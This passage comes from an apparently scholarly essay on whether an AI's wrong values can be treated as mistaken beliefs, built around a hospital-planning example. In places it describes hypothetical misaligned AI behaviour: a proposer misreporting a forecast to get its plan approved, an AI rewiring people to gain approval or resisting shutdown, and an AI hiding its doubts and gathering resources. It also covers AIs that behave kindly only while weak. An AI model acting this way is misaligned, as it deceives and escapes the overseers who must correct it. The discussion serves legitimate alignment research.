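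Three of their planner-reward pairs fit any behaviour at all. For an AI that proposes Plan A, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes A whatever the goal | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and proposes A by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for proposing A, 0 for anything else | It wants only to propose A, and succeeds |
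| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for proposing A, 0 for anything else | It hates proposing A, and always does what it hates |

All three descriptions seem silly, but preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule them out, at least in the version of this idea that Armstrong and Mindermann tested. That version measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner-reward pair that reproduces the AI's behaviour must contain about as much information as the behaviour itself. The silly pairs add only a line or two of code, so hardly anything can be shorter. A realistic planner needs more because it has to include the size of every effect that biases have on behaviour. In one study, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger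 for chocolate than for wine.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, they still fit when both are reversed, which adds only two minus signs to the description. An AI that tries to save lives with moderate skill is about as easy to describe as one that tries to end them and makes systematic mistakes.

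The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could invent a language in which the true description is a single symbol. They exclude such languages as unreasonable. They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that every realistic description is complex. The result about opposite goals is stronger because it needs only a language that can express a minus sign briefly, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone will not find the right goal.

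People routinely judge each other's aims, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. An evaluator would need such assumptions too. It might assume, for example, that a proposer with the mortality records in front of it generally believes them.

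The theorem lets us redescribe value errors as competence errors, and competence errors as value errors. Any bad plan can be explained by the hospital's own goal and a bad enough planner, which may seem to support the reduction claim. But suppose an AI with w = 20 misreads the death records and proposes Plan A by mistake. Under the description in the middle row of the table, this AI wanted to propose Plan A and succeeded. If being able to redescribe an error were enough to reduce it, every competence error would also reduce to a value error.

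### Same choices, different minds

Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions conflict. Constructivists think probabilities and utilities only summarise an agent's preferences. Patrick Maher, for example, called them "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, there is no further fact about whether the hospital AI has a bad forecast or a bad weight if its preferences are the same either way. Realists think beliefs exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, so one description may be true and the other false.

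*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a form of realism on which some differences between theories of an agent are real and others are only notational, like the difference between metres and inches. If we multiply all of an agent's probabilities by ten, every expected utility grows tenfold and nothing about the agent changes. We could also replace each probability with ten raised to that power, provided we rewrote the sums as products. Two theories describe the same psychology when a single rule translates all the beliefs of one into those of the other, another rule does the same for the utilities, and the preferences stay the same.

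State-dependent redescriptions fail this test. In the flu example, the same 10-point cut in waiting is worth 100 in a severe winter and 9.1 in a mild one, so no single rule can translate the original utility into the new one. The redescribed AI therefore makes the same choices but has a different psychology. By the same standard, the rotated traveller is a different person, because an event's new probability depends on its value as well as its old probability.

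An agent's attitude to risk can lead to the same choices as a wrong belief. An agent may believe that a severe winter has a 10 per cent chance but weigh it in its decisions as if the chance were 1 per cent. Its choices would match those of an agent that believes the chance is 1 per cent and has no special attitude to risk. On the usual reading, the two agents also have different psychologies, and neither error would be a wrong terminal value. A hospital that corrected the forecast would help only the agent with the wrong belief.

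### What happens when the agents learn the truth

When a source that both hospital AIs trust gives them the true figure of 4 deaths, the AI with w = 20 drops Plan A, but the AI with w = 2 proposes it again. Even a constructivist can accept this difference, because it is a difference in behavior. A true forecast corrects a false one but does not change a terminal value, unless some values are themselves beliefs about what is good, as a few philosophers have proposed.

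Not all evidence separates the two descriptions in this way. Take the AI that gives a severe winter a 10 per cent chance, and its redescription, which gives it 1 per cent. Suppose that early flu tests produce a result that is four times as likely before a severe winter as before a mild one. By Bayes' rule, each AI multiplies its odds of a severe winter by four:

| | Odds before | Odds after | New score of A | New score of B |
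|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with w = 2 | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 5.4 | 10 |
| The same AI, redescribed | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 6.8 | 12.6 |

Both agents switch to Plan B. They would also respond alike to any other test result, because Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of odds by the same number, so the adjusted utilities still cancel the difference in the starting odds.

An evaluator can tell the two AIs apart if both accept the same probability. If the hospital convinces them that the chance of a severe winter is 10 per cent, the original AI has nothing to change. The redescribed AI now scores Plan A at 0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 27.3 = −25.5 and Plan B at 18.2, so it switches. The evaluator therefore needs to establish at least one belief independently.

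Tsakas uses this idea to find out what the woman with the paralysed husband believes. An experimenter tells her that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but that there is a 50 per cent chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses mean nothing. The experimenter then offers her bets on whether the doctor is a charlatan. Some bets count only if her husband recovers, and others only if he does not. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care about the doctor's skill, so her feelings about money do not distort these bets.

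Suppose her bets imply a 20 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan if her husband recovers, and a 60 per cent chance if he does not. The overall chance of a charlatan is 50 per cent, so if x is her probability of recovery after the diagnosis, 0.2x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives x = 0.25. The chance that he recovers and the doctor is a charlatan is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 5 per cent. Dividing this by 50 per cent gives a 10 per cent chance that he recovers if the doctor is a charlatan. A charlatan's diagnosis is worthless, so 10 per cent was also her probability of recovery before she heard it.

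Another method compares an agent's choices under different amounts of information. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proved that choices under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other, can reveal both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. Applications include bias in hiring, loan approvals and medical advice. A loan officer who turns down one group more often may underestimate its members' ability to repay or may not want to lend to them, and only the underestimate is a mistake of fact.

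### Forecasts, new choices and influence

The easiest way to find out what a proposer believes is to ask it. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone exclude verbal reports, as Baccelli notes, but a hospital has no reason to exclude them. An honest AI with w = 2 will forecast 4 deaths, and an honest AI that underestimates the risk will forecast 0.4. But an AI with w = 2 could also report 0.4 to get its plan approved. The hospital can check a series of forecasts against what happens, though a forecast that turns out too low might still be a sincere mistake.

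New choices can also help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief, if the consequences are agreed. Suppose both AIs accept that closing a clinic would cut waits by 10 per cent and cause one extra death. The AI with w = 2 scores the closure at 10 − 2 = 8 and recommends it over doing nothing, while the AI with w = 20 scores it at 10 − 20 = −10 and refuses. The test fails if the AI with w = 20 internally divides every death figure by ten, because it then also scores the closure at 8.

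The economist Jacques Drèze noticed that agents reveal more when they can influence which state of the world comes about. Suppose both AIs in the flu example believe that a vaccination campaign would halve the chance of a severe winter under Plan A. To get the campaign, the original AI would give up as much as 4 points of its cut in waiting, but its redescription would give up only about 2.8. Baccelli proves that if an agent can shift the odds in enough independent ways, its choices fully reveal its beliefs. With three states, three independent sets of odds are enough. The proof assumes that influence is equally burdensome however the agent uses it, and that the importance of a state does not depend on the plan. Baccelli also finds that some agents who do not maximise expected utility reveal their beliefs without such influence.

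All these tests require someone to put the AI in the new situation, because its past behaviour may not predict what it will do there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this can be true even when an observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and knows that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was observed.

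In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit the earlier data equally well but predict different success rates for these patients. One predicts 20 per cent for treatment 0 and 80 per cent for treatment 1. The other predicts 80 per cent for treatment 0 and 40 per cent for treatment 1. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

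Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone how harmful or fair an AI believes its own decisions to be. The observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions, particularly when the new condition was already common in the earlier data. They see their results as a reason to design and study AI systems' models of the world directly. For a hospital, that would mean looking inside the proposer for the forecast of 4 or 0.4, which is possible only if the proposer keeps its forecasts separate from its aims.

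### Why redescription does not make an error correctable

A defender of the reduction claim could redescribe even the AI's response to the truth. When the AI with w = 2 hears that 4 people will die and still proposes Plan A, the defender can say that it has the hospital's weight of 20 but does not believe the figure. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that such a description always exists. An agent's behaviour includes its reactions to what it is told, so watching it in more situations only adds to the behaviour that the planner must reproduce.

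This supports the descriptive form of the claim but not the strong form. Under the reduction claim, an evaluator was supposed to be able to fix a value error by supplying the missing knowledge. But this AI keeps its supposed false belief whatever evidence the evaluator offers, including the true figure and the source's track record. It resembles the agent in Xu and colleagues' model that keeps exploiting a security flaw no matter how often it is caught, because its estimate of the risk cannot rise high enough to deter it.

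Calling the fault a wrong belief would also lead the hospital to improve the AI's data when it needs to change the weight. Experiments on trained models can test which repair works.

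## Would a mind that knew more come to value the right things?

Better data might correct the weight an AI gives to deaths if that weight were a belief. Some philosophers think that wanting something follows, or ought to follow, from judging it good. On their view, an AI that gives deaths a weight of 2 is mistaken about how bad a death is, and a mind that knew enough would not make that mistake. The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute this idea mathematically.

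### Desire as belief

Lewis called the idea the desire-as-belief thesis. In its simplest form, a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good:

U(p) = P(p is good)

Here p is a proposition, such as "the board adopts Plan A". U(p) is how strongly the agent wants p to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability she assigns to a proposition.

In papers from 1988 and 1996, Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with learning by Bayes' rule. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate the argument in a few lines. It needs one more premise, which they call invariance. Learning that p is true must leave the agent's desire for p unchanged:

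U(p) after learning p = U(p) before learning p

If the thesis is true both before and after she learns p, we can replace each desire with the matching belief:

P(p is good, given p) = P(p is good)

So the agent can never treat the truth of p as evidence about whether p is good. She may start out seeing the two as unrelated, but ordinary learning will soon change that. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 50% chance that the board will adopt Plan A and a 50% chance that the plan is good, and sees no connection between the two. Then a colleague she trusts tells her that this board never adopts a good plan.

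| | Chance before the remark | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Board adopts Plan A, which is good | 25% | 0 |
| Board adopts Plan A, which is not good | 25% | 33% |
| Board rejects Plan A, which is good | 25% | 33% |
| Board rejects Plan A, which is not good | 25% | 33% |

The nurse now gives Plan A one chance in three of being good, so by the thesis her desire for its adoption is 1/3. But if she hears that the board has adopted it, she will conclude that it is bad and her desire will drop to 0, which breaks invariance. News of this kind can break invariance for almost anyone who is not already certain about what is good. Lewis concluded that, except in trivial cases, the thesis "collapses into contradiction".

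### Replies to Lewis

The weak point is invariance. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) shows that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using. That theory, Jeffrey's, measures how welcome a proposition would be as news, so a proposition the agent already knows has a value of 0. Suppose surviving the day is worth 100 points more to a patient than dying. If she thinks her chances are even, news of survival is worth 50 points and news of death −50. If she is 99 per cent sure of surviving, the figures are 1 and −99, and once she is certain, survival is worth 0. The value of the news has changed, but she still prefers living to dying by exactly as much as before.

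Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, found a different gap in Lewis's proof. Lewis assumed that "p is good" stands for the same proposition whoever is thinking it and whatever else they believe. But some philosophers think that "good" means roughly "I approve of this". If so, the content of the belief can change whenever the agent's state of mind changes, and the proof fails because it needs that content to stay fixed. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy to be satisfying.

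This does not support the reduction claim. If an AI's belief that Plan A is good just means that it believes Plan A meets its own standards, then the belief of the AI with w = 2 is true, and the hospital has no false belief to correct. Hájek and Pettit have a more promising version for the word "right". An option might be right for an agent when it does the most expected good by that agent's probabilities, with "good" meaning the same for everyone. Two agents who disagree about what is right may then only have different information, which they can share. Sharing information would help the AI with the false forecast, but that AI's weight was already fine.

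Even without invariance, the simple thesis faces a counterexample from Bradley and Stefánsson. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann, and just as sure about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. But if desires equal probabilities, the probability that it would be good to save both has to be about 1.9, and no probability can exceed 1. With six friends in the water, the probability that it would be good to save any particular one could be at most one in six. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, had suggested that the thesis might survive in causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it is merely evidence for. But the counterexample also refutes the simple version of the thesis in causal decision theory.

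The fault lies in treating "good" as all or nothing. The hospital needs more than that, since an AI with a weight of 2 and an AI with a weight of 20 can both be certain that deaths are bad. The philosopher John Broome proposed that a rational agent's desire should equal the amount of good she expects:

V(p) = sum over all levels i of (i × probability that the world is good to degree i, given p)

Bradley and Stefánsson show that this follows from Jeffrey's theory once we sort possible worlds by how good they are. The worlds' numbers must change as the agent learns, as they did for the patient, but their order can stay the same.

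On Broome's version, a wrong priority can be a belief. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the proper weight on a death is 20 and a 90 per cent chance that deaths don't matter. Its expected weight is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it scores Plan A at 22 and proposes it. This value error is also a mistaken opinion, and the question is what could change it.

### When facts bear on values

Mortality figures might not change it. Bradley and List describe each possible world as a pair: everything that is true about what happens, and everything that is true about what is good. They then suppose that the agent treats the two as independent:

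P(world) = P(its non-evaluative facts) × P(its evaluative facts)

With this condition, desire-as-belief and invariance are both true of desires about non-evaluative matters, provided that the belief that something is good is purely evaluative. Learning more facts never breaks them. Bradley and List wanted to show that Lewis's contradiction is avoidable, and they succeed. But the same condition has an awkward consequence for the reduction claim. By Bayes' rule,

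P(value claim, given a fact) = P(fact) × P(value claim) / P(fact) = P(value claim)

An agent like this has values that are beliefs about what is good, but it can learn every non-evaluative fact, including what will happen in the future, without changing them. The AI above could read the complete mortality records and still think there was a 90 per cent chance that deaths don't matter.

Bradley and List, however, think facts can change an agent's evaluative beliefs when the agent regards them as evidence about what is good. The obvious example of such evidence is what people say. Suppose the hospital's doctors tell the AI that the proper weight is 20. How much the AI changes its evaluative beliefs depends on how likely it thinks the doctors would have been to say this if deaths didn't matter.

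| Chance of the doctors saying "20" if it is true | Chance if deaths don't matter | AI's new weight | New score of Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 | −10 |
| 90% | 45% | 3.6 | 15.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 2 | 22 |

Plan B still scores 10, so only the AI in the top row switches. The AI in the bottom row thinks doctors would say this regardless, perhaps because their training taught them to, so their opinion has no effect. It knows what the doctors think but doesn't take their opinion as a guide to what is good.

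The doctors' saying "20" is a non-evaluative fact, like a death count. An AI that treats facts and values as fully independent must ignore it when forming its values, along with the entire written record of moral philosophy. Someone has to build the link between testimony and value into the AI's starting beliefs, which is roughly what designers of value-learning systems try to do.

An agent can also believe something is good without wanting it. Bradley and Stefánsson read desire-as-belief as a requirement of rationality. An ideally rational agent's desires would match its beliefs about the good, but real agents can fall short. An AI might be quite sure that the weight should be 20 and still rank plans using a weight of 2. It would then still propose Plan A, even though we could call it irrational.

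### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim that knowledge need not improve an agent's goals. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, Bostrom's term for a terminal value. The usual example is an AI of superhuman ability whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. If intelligence is only that, the thesis is hard to deny, because none of these skills includes choosing good ends.

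*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the move from the claim that such an AI is possible to the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts the possibility but disputes the expectation. It argues that among AIs that compete and improve themselves, goals that favour gaining intelligence and keeping options open should tend to win out over goals that don't. This gives little reason to hope for kindness, since the paper predicts that the winning goal will be the pursuit of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips.

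The strong form of the reduction claim is false if even one well-informed mind could have a bad aim, because better knowledge would then not correct every value error. A hospital choosing an AI will care more about how likely a well-informed AI is to have a bad aim.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the orthogonality thesis is used in arguments that AI could destroy humanity. They argue that the thesis is plausible only if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given ends. But the claim that AI could surpass us and escape our control is plausible only if the word means general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to think about which ends to have. Anyone who relies on both claims is therefore using the word in two senses. This is a fair warning, but a machine might not need general intelligence in the full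 human sense to do great damage. And a machine that could reconsider its goals wouldn't necessarily have a reason to change them.

Moral realists, who believe that some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks, have a more direct objection. If there are moral truths, a mind far cleverer than ours should be able to discover them, and a fully rational one should act on them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who cannot see how to accept the practical version of the thesis and still regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Education does seem to improve people, but they usually start school with some sympathy for others that it can build on, and an AI might have none.

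The realist's last step, from discovering the good to pursuing it, also relies on something like desire-as-belief. Even if that step works, the hospital may not get what it wanted. Suppose the true weight on a death is 35. An AI that discovered this would be right about morality but wrong by the hospital's standard of 20, and it might refuse plans the hospital was keen to carry out.

### Petersen's route from coherence to ethics

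A less direct argument does not depend on moral truths. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) starts from the fact that even a silly goal like maximising paperclips is too vague to program. The goal doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal was.

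It seems impossible for an AI to learn a better final goal, for a reason Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI revises its final goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, it has changed without learning anything. Petersen proposes a standard too formal to count as a goal, which is how well the AI's beliefs, plans and half-specified aims fit together. People seem to improve their aims this way. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over cash, we think that his values have changed and that he is better for it.

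Getting from coherence to ethics takes several more steps, and the first concerns an agent's future selves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to mild pain next Wednesday. Bostrom commented that this man might have odd ends and still be excellent at choosing means. Petersen answers with Sharon Street's version of the story, in which a woman called Hortense books an operation for a Tuesday and saves money by skimping on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday arrives and will try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Her present and future selves work against each other, which makes it hard for her to achieve anything. Bostrom himself expects capable AIs to protect their goals from later change.

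Next, Petersen argues that an AI would see no sharp boundaries between selves. Software can copy itself and exchange parts, so an AI would see no sharp difference between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. It would also see its human designers as predecessors whose goals it carries on, and it would find no sharp line between their goals and other people's. An AI that tried to make all those goals cohere would be doing something very like ethical reasoning. If its task were to make paperclips, it would at least make ones that somebody could use.

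Petersen estimates about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical. He admits that his argument does not apply to a goal simple enough to program in full. He also mentions Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula, bent on maximising suffering, seems possible.

Petersen's argument has some force for an AI told to cut waiting times without causing "too many" deaths, because that AI has to decide how many is too many, and the hospital's purposes are the natural place to look. But an AI that came out of training with w = 2 has nothing left to decide. Its plans are consistent, and it can cooperate with copies of itself that also use 2. Petersen would have to persuade it that the hospital's intentions are part of its own goal, and an AI that already believed this would not have the value error.

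### Errors of philosophy

Wei Dai sees some value errors as failures of philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about questions that no agreed method can settle. Such errors may be neither false beliefs about the world nor arbitrary preferences. Dai's dispute with Paul Christiano was about how urgent a problem moral mistakes by well-meaning AI are.

An AI could know everything about the four patients who die under Plan A, including how long each would otherwise have lived, and still reason that since everybody dies eventually, Plan A causes no deaths that would not have happened anyway. It might then set its weight on deaths to 0. The factual premises are all true, but the conclusion is foolish, and the AI would do better to learn how to think about death than to collect more data on it. Competent people disagree about whether to count lives or years of life, which is a harder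 case of the same kind.

If philosophical understanding counts as knowledge, the reduction claim becomes much more plausible but less useful. A hospital can check a forecast against the death register, but it has no similar record for checking philosophical claims. An evaluator would have to recognise a bad argument about values that the proposer had accepted, and two AIs with similar training may well find the same bad arguments convincing.

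Dai has come to doubt that an AI can be both philosophically competent and fully aligned with its users. Philosophers have not worked out what values are, so a competent thinker should be unsure about them. An AI that is unsure must allow that an objective morality might exist and conflict with what its users want, so it cannot be certain that serving them is right. Dai thinks such an AI might prefer to gather resources and keep its options open until it knew more. Training it to be obedient could push it towards a convenient philosophy, such as a confident denial that objective morality exists, or teach it to hide its doubts.

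This assumes, as Dai says, that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does. Designers might try to separate the two, with one system that studies philosophy but takes no action and another that follows instructions. But the more complete the separation, the less philosophical discoveries will improve the second system's aims.

### The machine that knows it is making a mistake

AI researchers have their own version of this argument. In a familiar story, people tell a superintelligent machine to make them happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI that has learned to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that an AI clever enough to control a galaxy would be able to tell a smiley from a human face.

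Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, goes further and calls such a machine incoherent. If it can outwit humanity, it must know that its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. Its programmers then tell it that the dopamine drip is just the kind of absurd result that these faults produce. The scenario requires the machine to reply "I don't care". Loosemore thinks that reply depends on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine treats its conclusions as final while knowing that its reasoning can fail.

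Programmers could also make the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky had suggested that such a machine might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. He expects even a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to work more like a human mind, with many weak constraints instead of one rigid goal.

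Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes a similar objection that does not depend on Loosemore's theory of machine design. She argues that understanding what people mean is a large part of intelligence, and that a system without that common sense could not outwit anyone.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He argued that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, probably better than they did, but would act on that understanding only if its goal referred to what they meant. Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Bensinger's machine is obedient, in that it cares all too much about the goal its programmers wrote down, but it has no interest in the goal they had in mind. MIRI's research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares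 this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent.

Bensinger thinks timing makes the problem worse, because programmers have to set the goal while the system is still too simple to help them. They might tell it to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand those values, but then they must specify what "better" means, and an error in that definition will persist after the system becomes smarter than they are.

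Loosemore later clarified that he was asking why a machine that reasons so badly about human happiness should be expected to reason flawlessly about how to stop us from switching it off. He said he had never argued that a machine too dumb to be friendly must also be too dumb to be dangerous.

Loosemore would be right if the drip came from bad reasoning. All the limits on his list are reasons for a machine to doubt its conclusions, including its conclusion about what "happy" means, and a machine that ignored them in one area would probably blunder in others. But the AI with w = 2 does not believe the hospital meant 2. If the hospital tells it "we meant 20", it can agree, store the fact, use it to predict the hospital's complaints, and still propose Plan A without inconsistency. Loosemore's argument therefore requires the premise that the machine is trying to do what its makers intended. Only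 then does evidence about their intentions show the machine that it has gone wrong. Bensinger's argument requires only that training or programming could have given the machine some other goal.

Loosemore was right on one point, since today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, which are much closer to his web of weak constraints than to the logical machines he criticised. But neural networks can also learn the wrong goal, as those Pan and colleagues trained on faulty rewards did.

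### What language models changed

By 2023, people could study this question using a real AI system. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should find this encouraging.

His argument was about an explicit function that anyone could consult to find out how good an outcome is. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, since it might lie or say nothing. GPT-4 came close to providing one, because people could ask it which outcomes were good and get answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. Many people misread the argument. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

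Barnett thinks MIRI had expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom flooded the room because Mickey's instruction left out most of what he cared about. A language model asked to fill a cauldron will generally stop when the cauldron is full. A year after first making his argument, Barnett restated it without MIRI's vocabulary. He said people had feared that AI would follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous, and that language models mostly don't do this.

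Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. The complexity of human values mattered to him because it means designers have more to instil in an AI's preferences, where a small error could be fatal. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual-motion machine, which are welcome but don't address the main difficulty. Another critic remarked that a program could equally well telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a language model, unlike the stranger, can be part of the decision-making system, with access to that system's reasoning and at its speed.

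Soares worried instead that an AI could handle ethical dilemmas as well as an ordinary person without having found a goal that a far more powerful system could safely pursue as hard as it can. Small flaws in its understanding of human values might be harmless in conversation but do great harm in a plan to remake the world. The disagreement was partly about what "human values" are. Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked, while MIRI's researchers often meant what people would conclude after long and careful reflection.

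Barnett seems to have the stronger argument about literalness. His evidence does not show that an AI will use its moral knowledge in choosing what to do, and he does not claim that it does. A proposer might correctly say that the hospital would never accept four deaths for a 30 per cent cut in waiting, yet still rank its plans with w = 2. To be more optimistic, we need the further premise that when a model behaves well, it does so because of the values it can describe. Some of Barnett's supporters put the burden of proof on the other side, asking how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, when training plainly changes how it behaves. Yudkowsky's side must assume that good behaviour in ordinary cases is weak evidence about behaviour in extreme ones.

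### Why Soares does not call it a skill issue

Soares has warned against treating misaligned goals as a "skill issue", gamers' slang for losing because you aren't good enough. He describes two AIs that look the same in training. Both tell people jokes, bring them flowers and listen to their troubles.

One of them pursues happiness, but its idea of happiness differs from ours in cases that never came up in training. When it becomes powerful, it locks each person in a well-defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other has a jumble of desires for things like energy and memory, and never pursued happiness. Together, those desires happened to make it act kindly while it was weak. Once it is powerful, they no longer do, and it spends most of the universe on things that have little to do with people.

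Soares accepts that a smarter AI would know that drugged prisoners aren't happy. But what the AI knows about the word "happiness" may be separate from what it pursues, even if its designers used the same word for both. Greater intelligence improves its knowledge of the word without necessarily changing its aim. The two AIs also need different repairs. Designers have to correct the first one's concept of happiness, including in extreme cases, and get the second to care about happiness at all.

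Soares allows that ignorance could be part of the problem for more ambitious goals. If designers want an AI to aim at whatever humanity would choose after long reflection, the AI may have trouble even representing that target, because people have written far less about a truly good future than about happy people.

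## Can an AI be built so that its value errors are errors of fact?

Designers could make an AI's priorities depend on facts. Instead of giving the hospital AI a weight on deaths, they could tell it to do what the hospital wants and let it work out the weight. If the AI then used w = 2, it would be mistaken about what the hospital wants, and evidence about the hospital could correct the mistake.

### Assistance games

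*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game for a human and a robot, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what that is, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the human act.

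The robot's goal is always to get the human as much reward as possible. When people's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot forms a belief about how to achieve that goal. It does not copy their desire for coffee, which nobody would want it to have. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the 2016 paper, gives three principles for such machines. Their only objective is to satisfy human preferences, they start out uncertain what those are, and their ultimate evidence is human behaviour.

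The robot chooses the act with the highest expected score:

expected score of a plan = sum over everything the human might want of (probability that they want it × score of the plan if they do)

Suppose the hospital AI knows that the weight on deaths is either 2 or 20.

| | Score if w = 2 | Score if w = 20 | Expected score at even odds | Expected score with 95% on w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 22 | −50 | −14 | 18.4 |
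| Plan B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask, then choose | 22 | 10 | 16 | 21.4 |

If w is equally likely to be 2 or 20 and the AI can't ask which it is, it picks Plan B. It scores Plan A at −14, just as it would if it were certain that w was 11, the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with nothing more to learn should act on its average estimate. But if the AI can ask the hospital first, it will choose A when the answer is 2 and B when the answer is 20. Asking first scores 16 on average, 6 points more than choosing B without asking.

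Now suppose the AI assumes that the hospital's board approves 95 per cent of the plans it likes and 5 per cent of those it dislikes. The board once approved a plan much like A at the end of a long meeting, when nobody had read the figures on deaths. That approval raises the AI's probability that w = 2 from 50 to 95 per cent, and it switches to Plan A. Its wrong priority is a false belief, which further evidence can correct. If the board then rejects Plan A, the probability returns to 50 per cent and the AI goes back to Plan B.

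However, the AI has less reason to ask when it is confident. At 95 per cent confidence, asking gains only 3 points. If a question took up board time worth 4 points, the AI would have asked before the misleading approval but not after it.

### Asking in practice

Language models can now play a version of this game. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that writes several guesses at what a user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

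On a test of household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked less when they reasoned more. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that handle both images and text, which were told to ask for clarification when they were unsure what a speaker was referring to. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to ask a suitable question about it. Designers therefore can't assume that a capable model will have the uncertainty that an assistance game relies on.

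The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built also depends on a language model for its guesses, its simulated user and its estimate of how good each action would be. If the model's guesses never include the possibility that a hospital might care about deaths, the assistant will have no reason to ask about them. The assistant also takes as given a setting for how bad a wrong action is. When users can easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acts before asking, which is sensible for a draft letter. For Plan A, somebody would have to enter how bad it is to correct the mistake a year late, and the assistant would use that number even if it was too low.

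### A written goal as evidence

Designers usually write a goal down, and an AI can treat what they wrote as evidence too. This is the idea of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that designers tend to write goals that work well in the situations they have in mind:

probability of writing this goal, given the true one ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the designer's tests)

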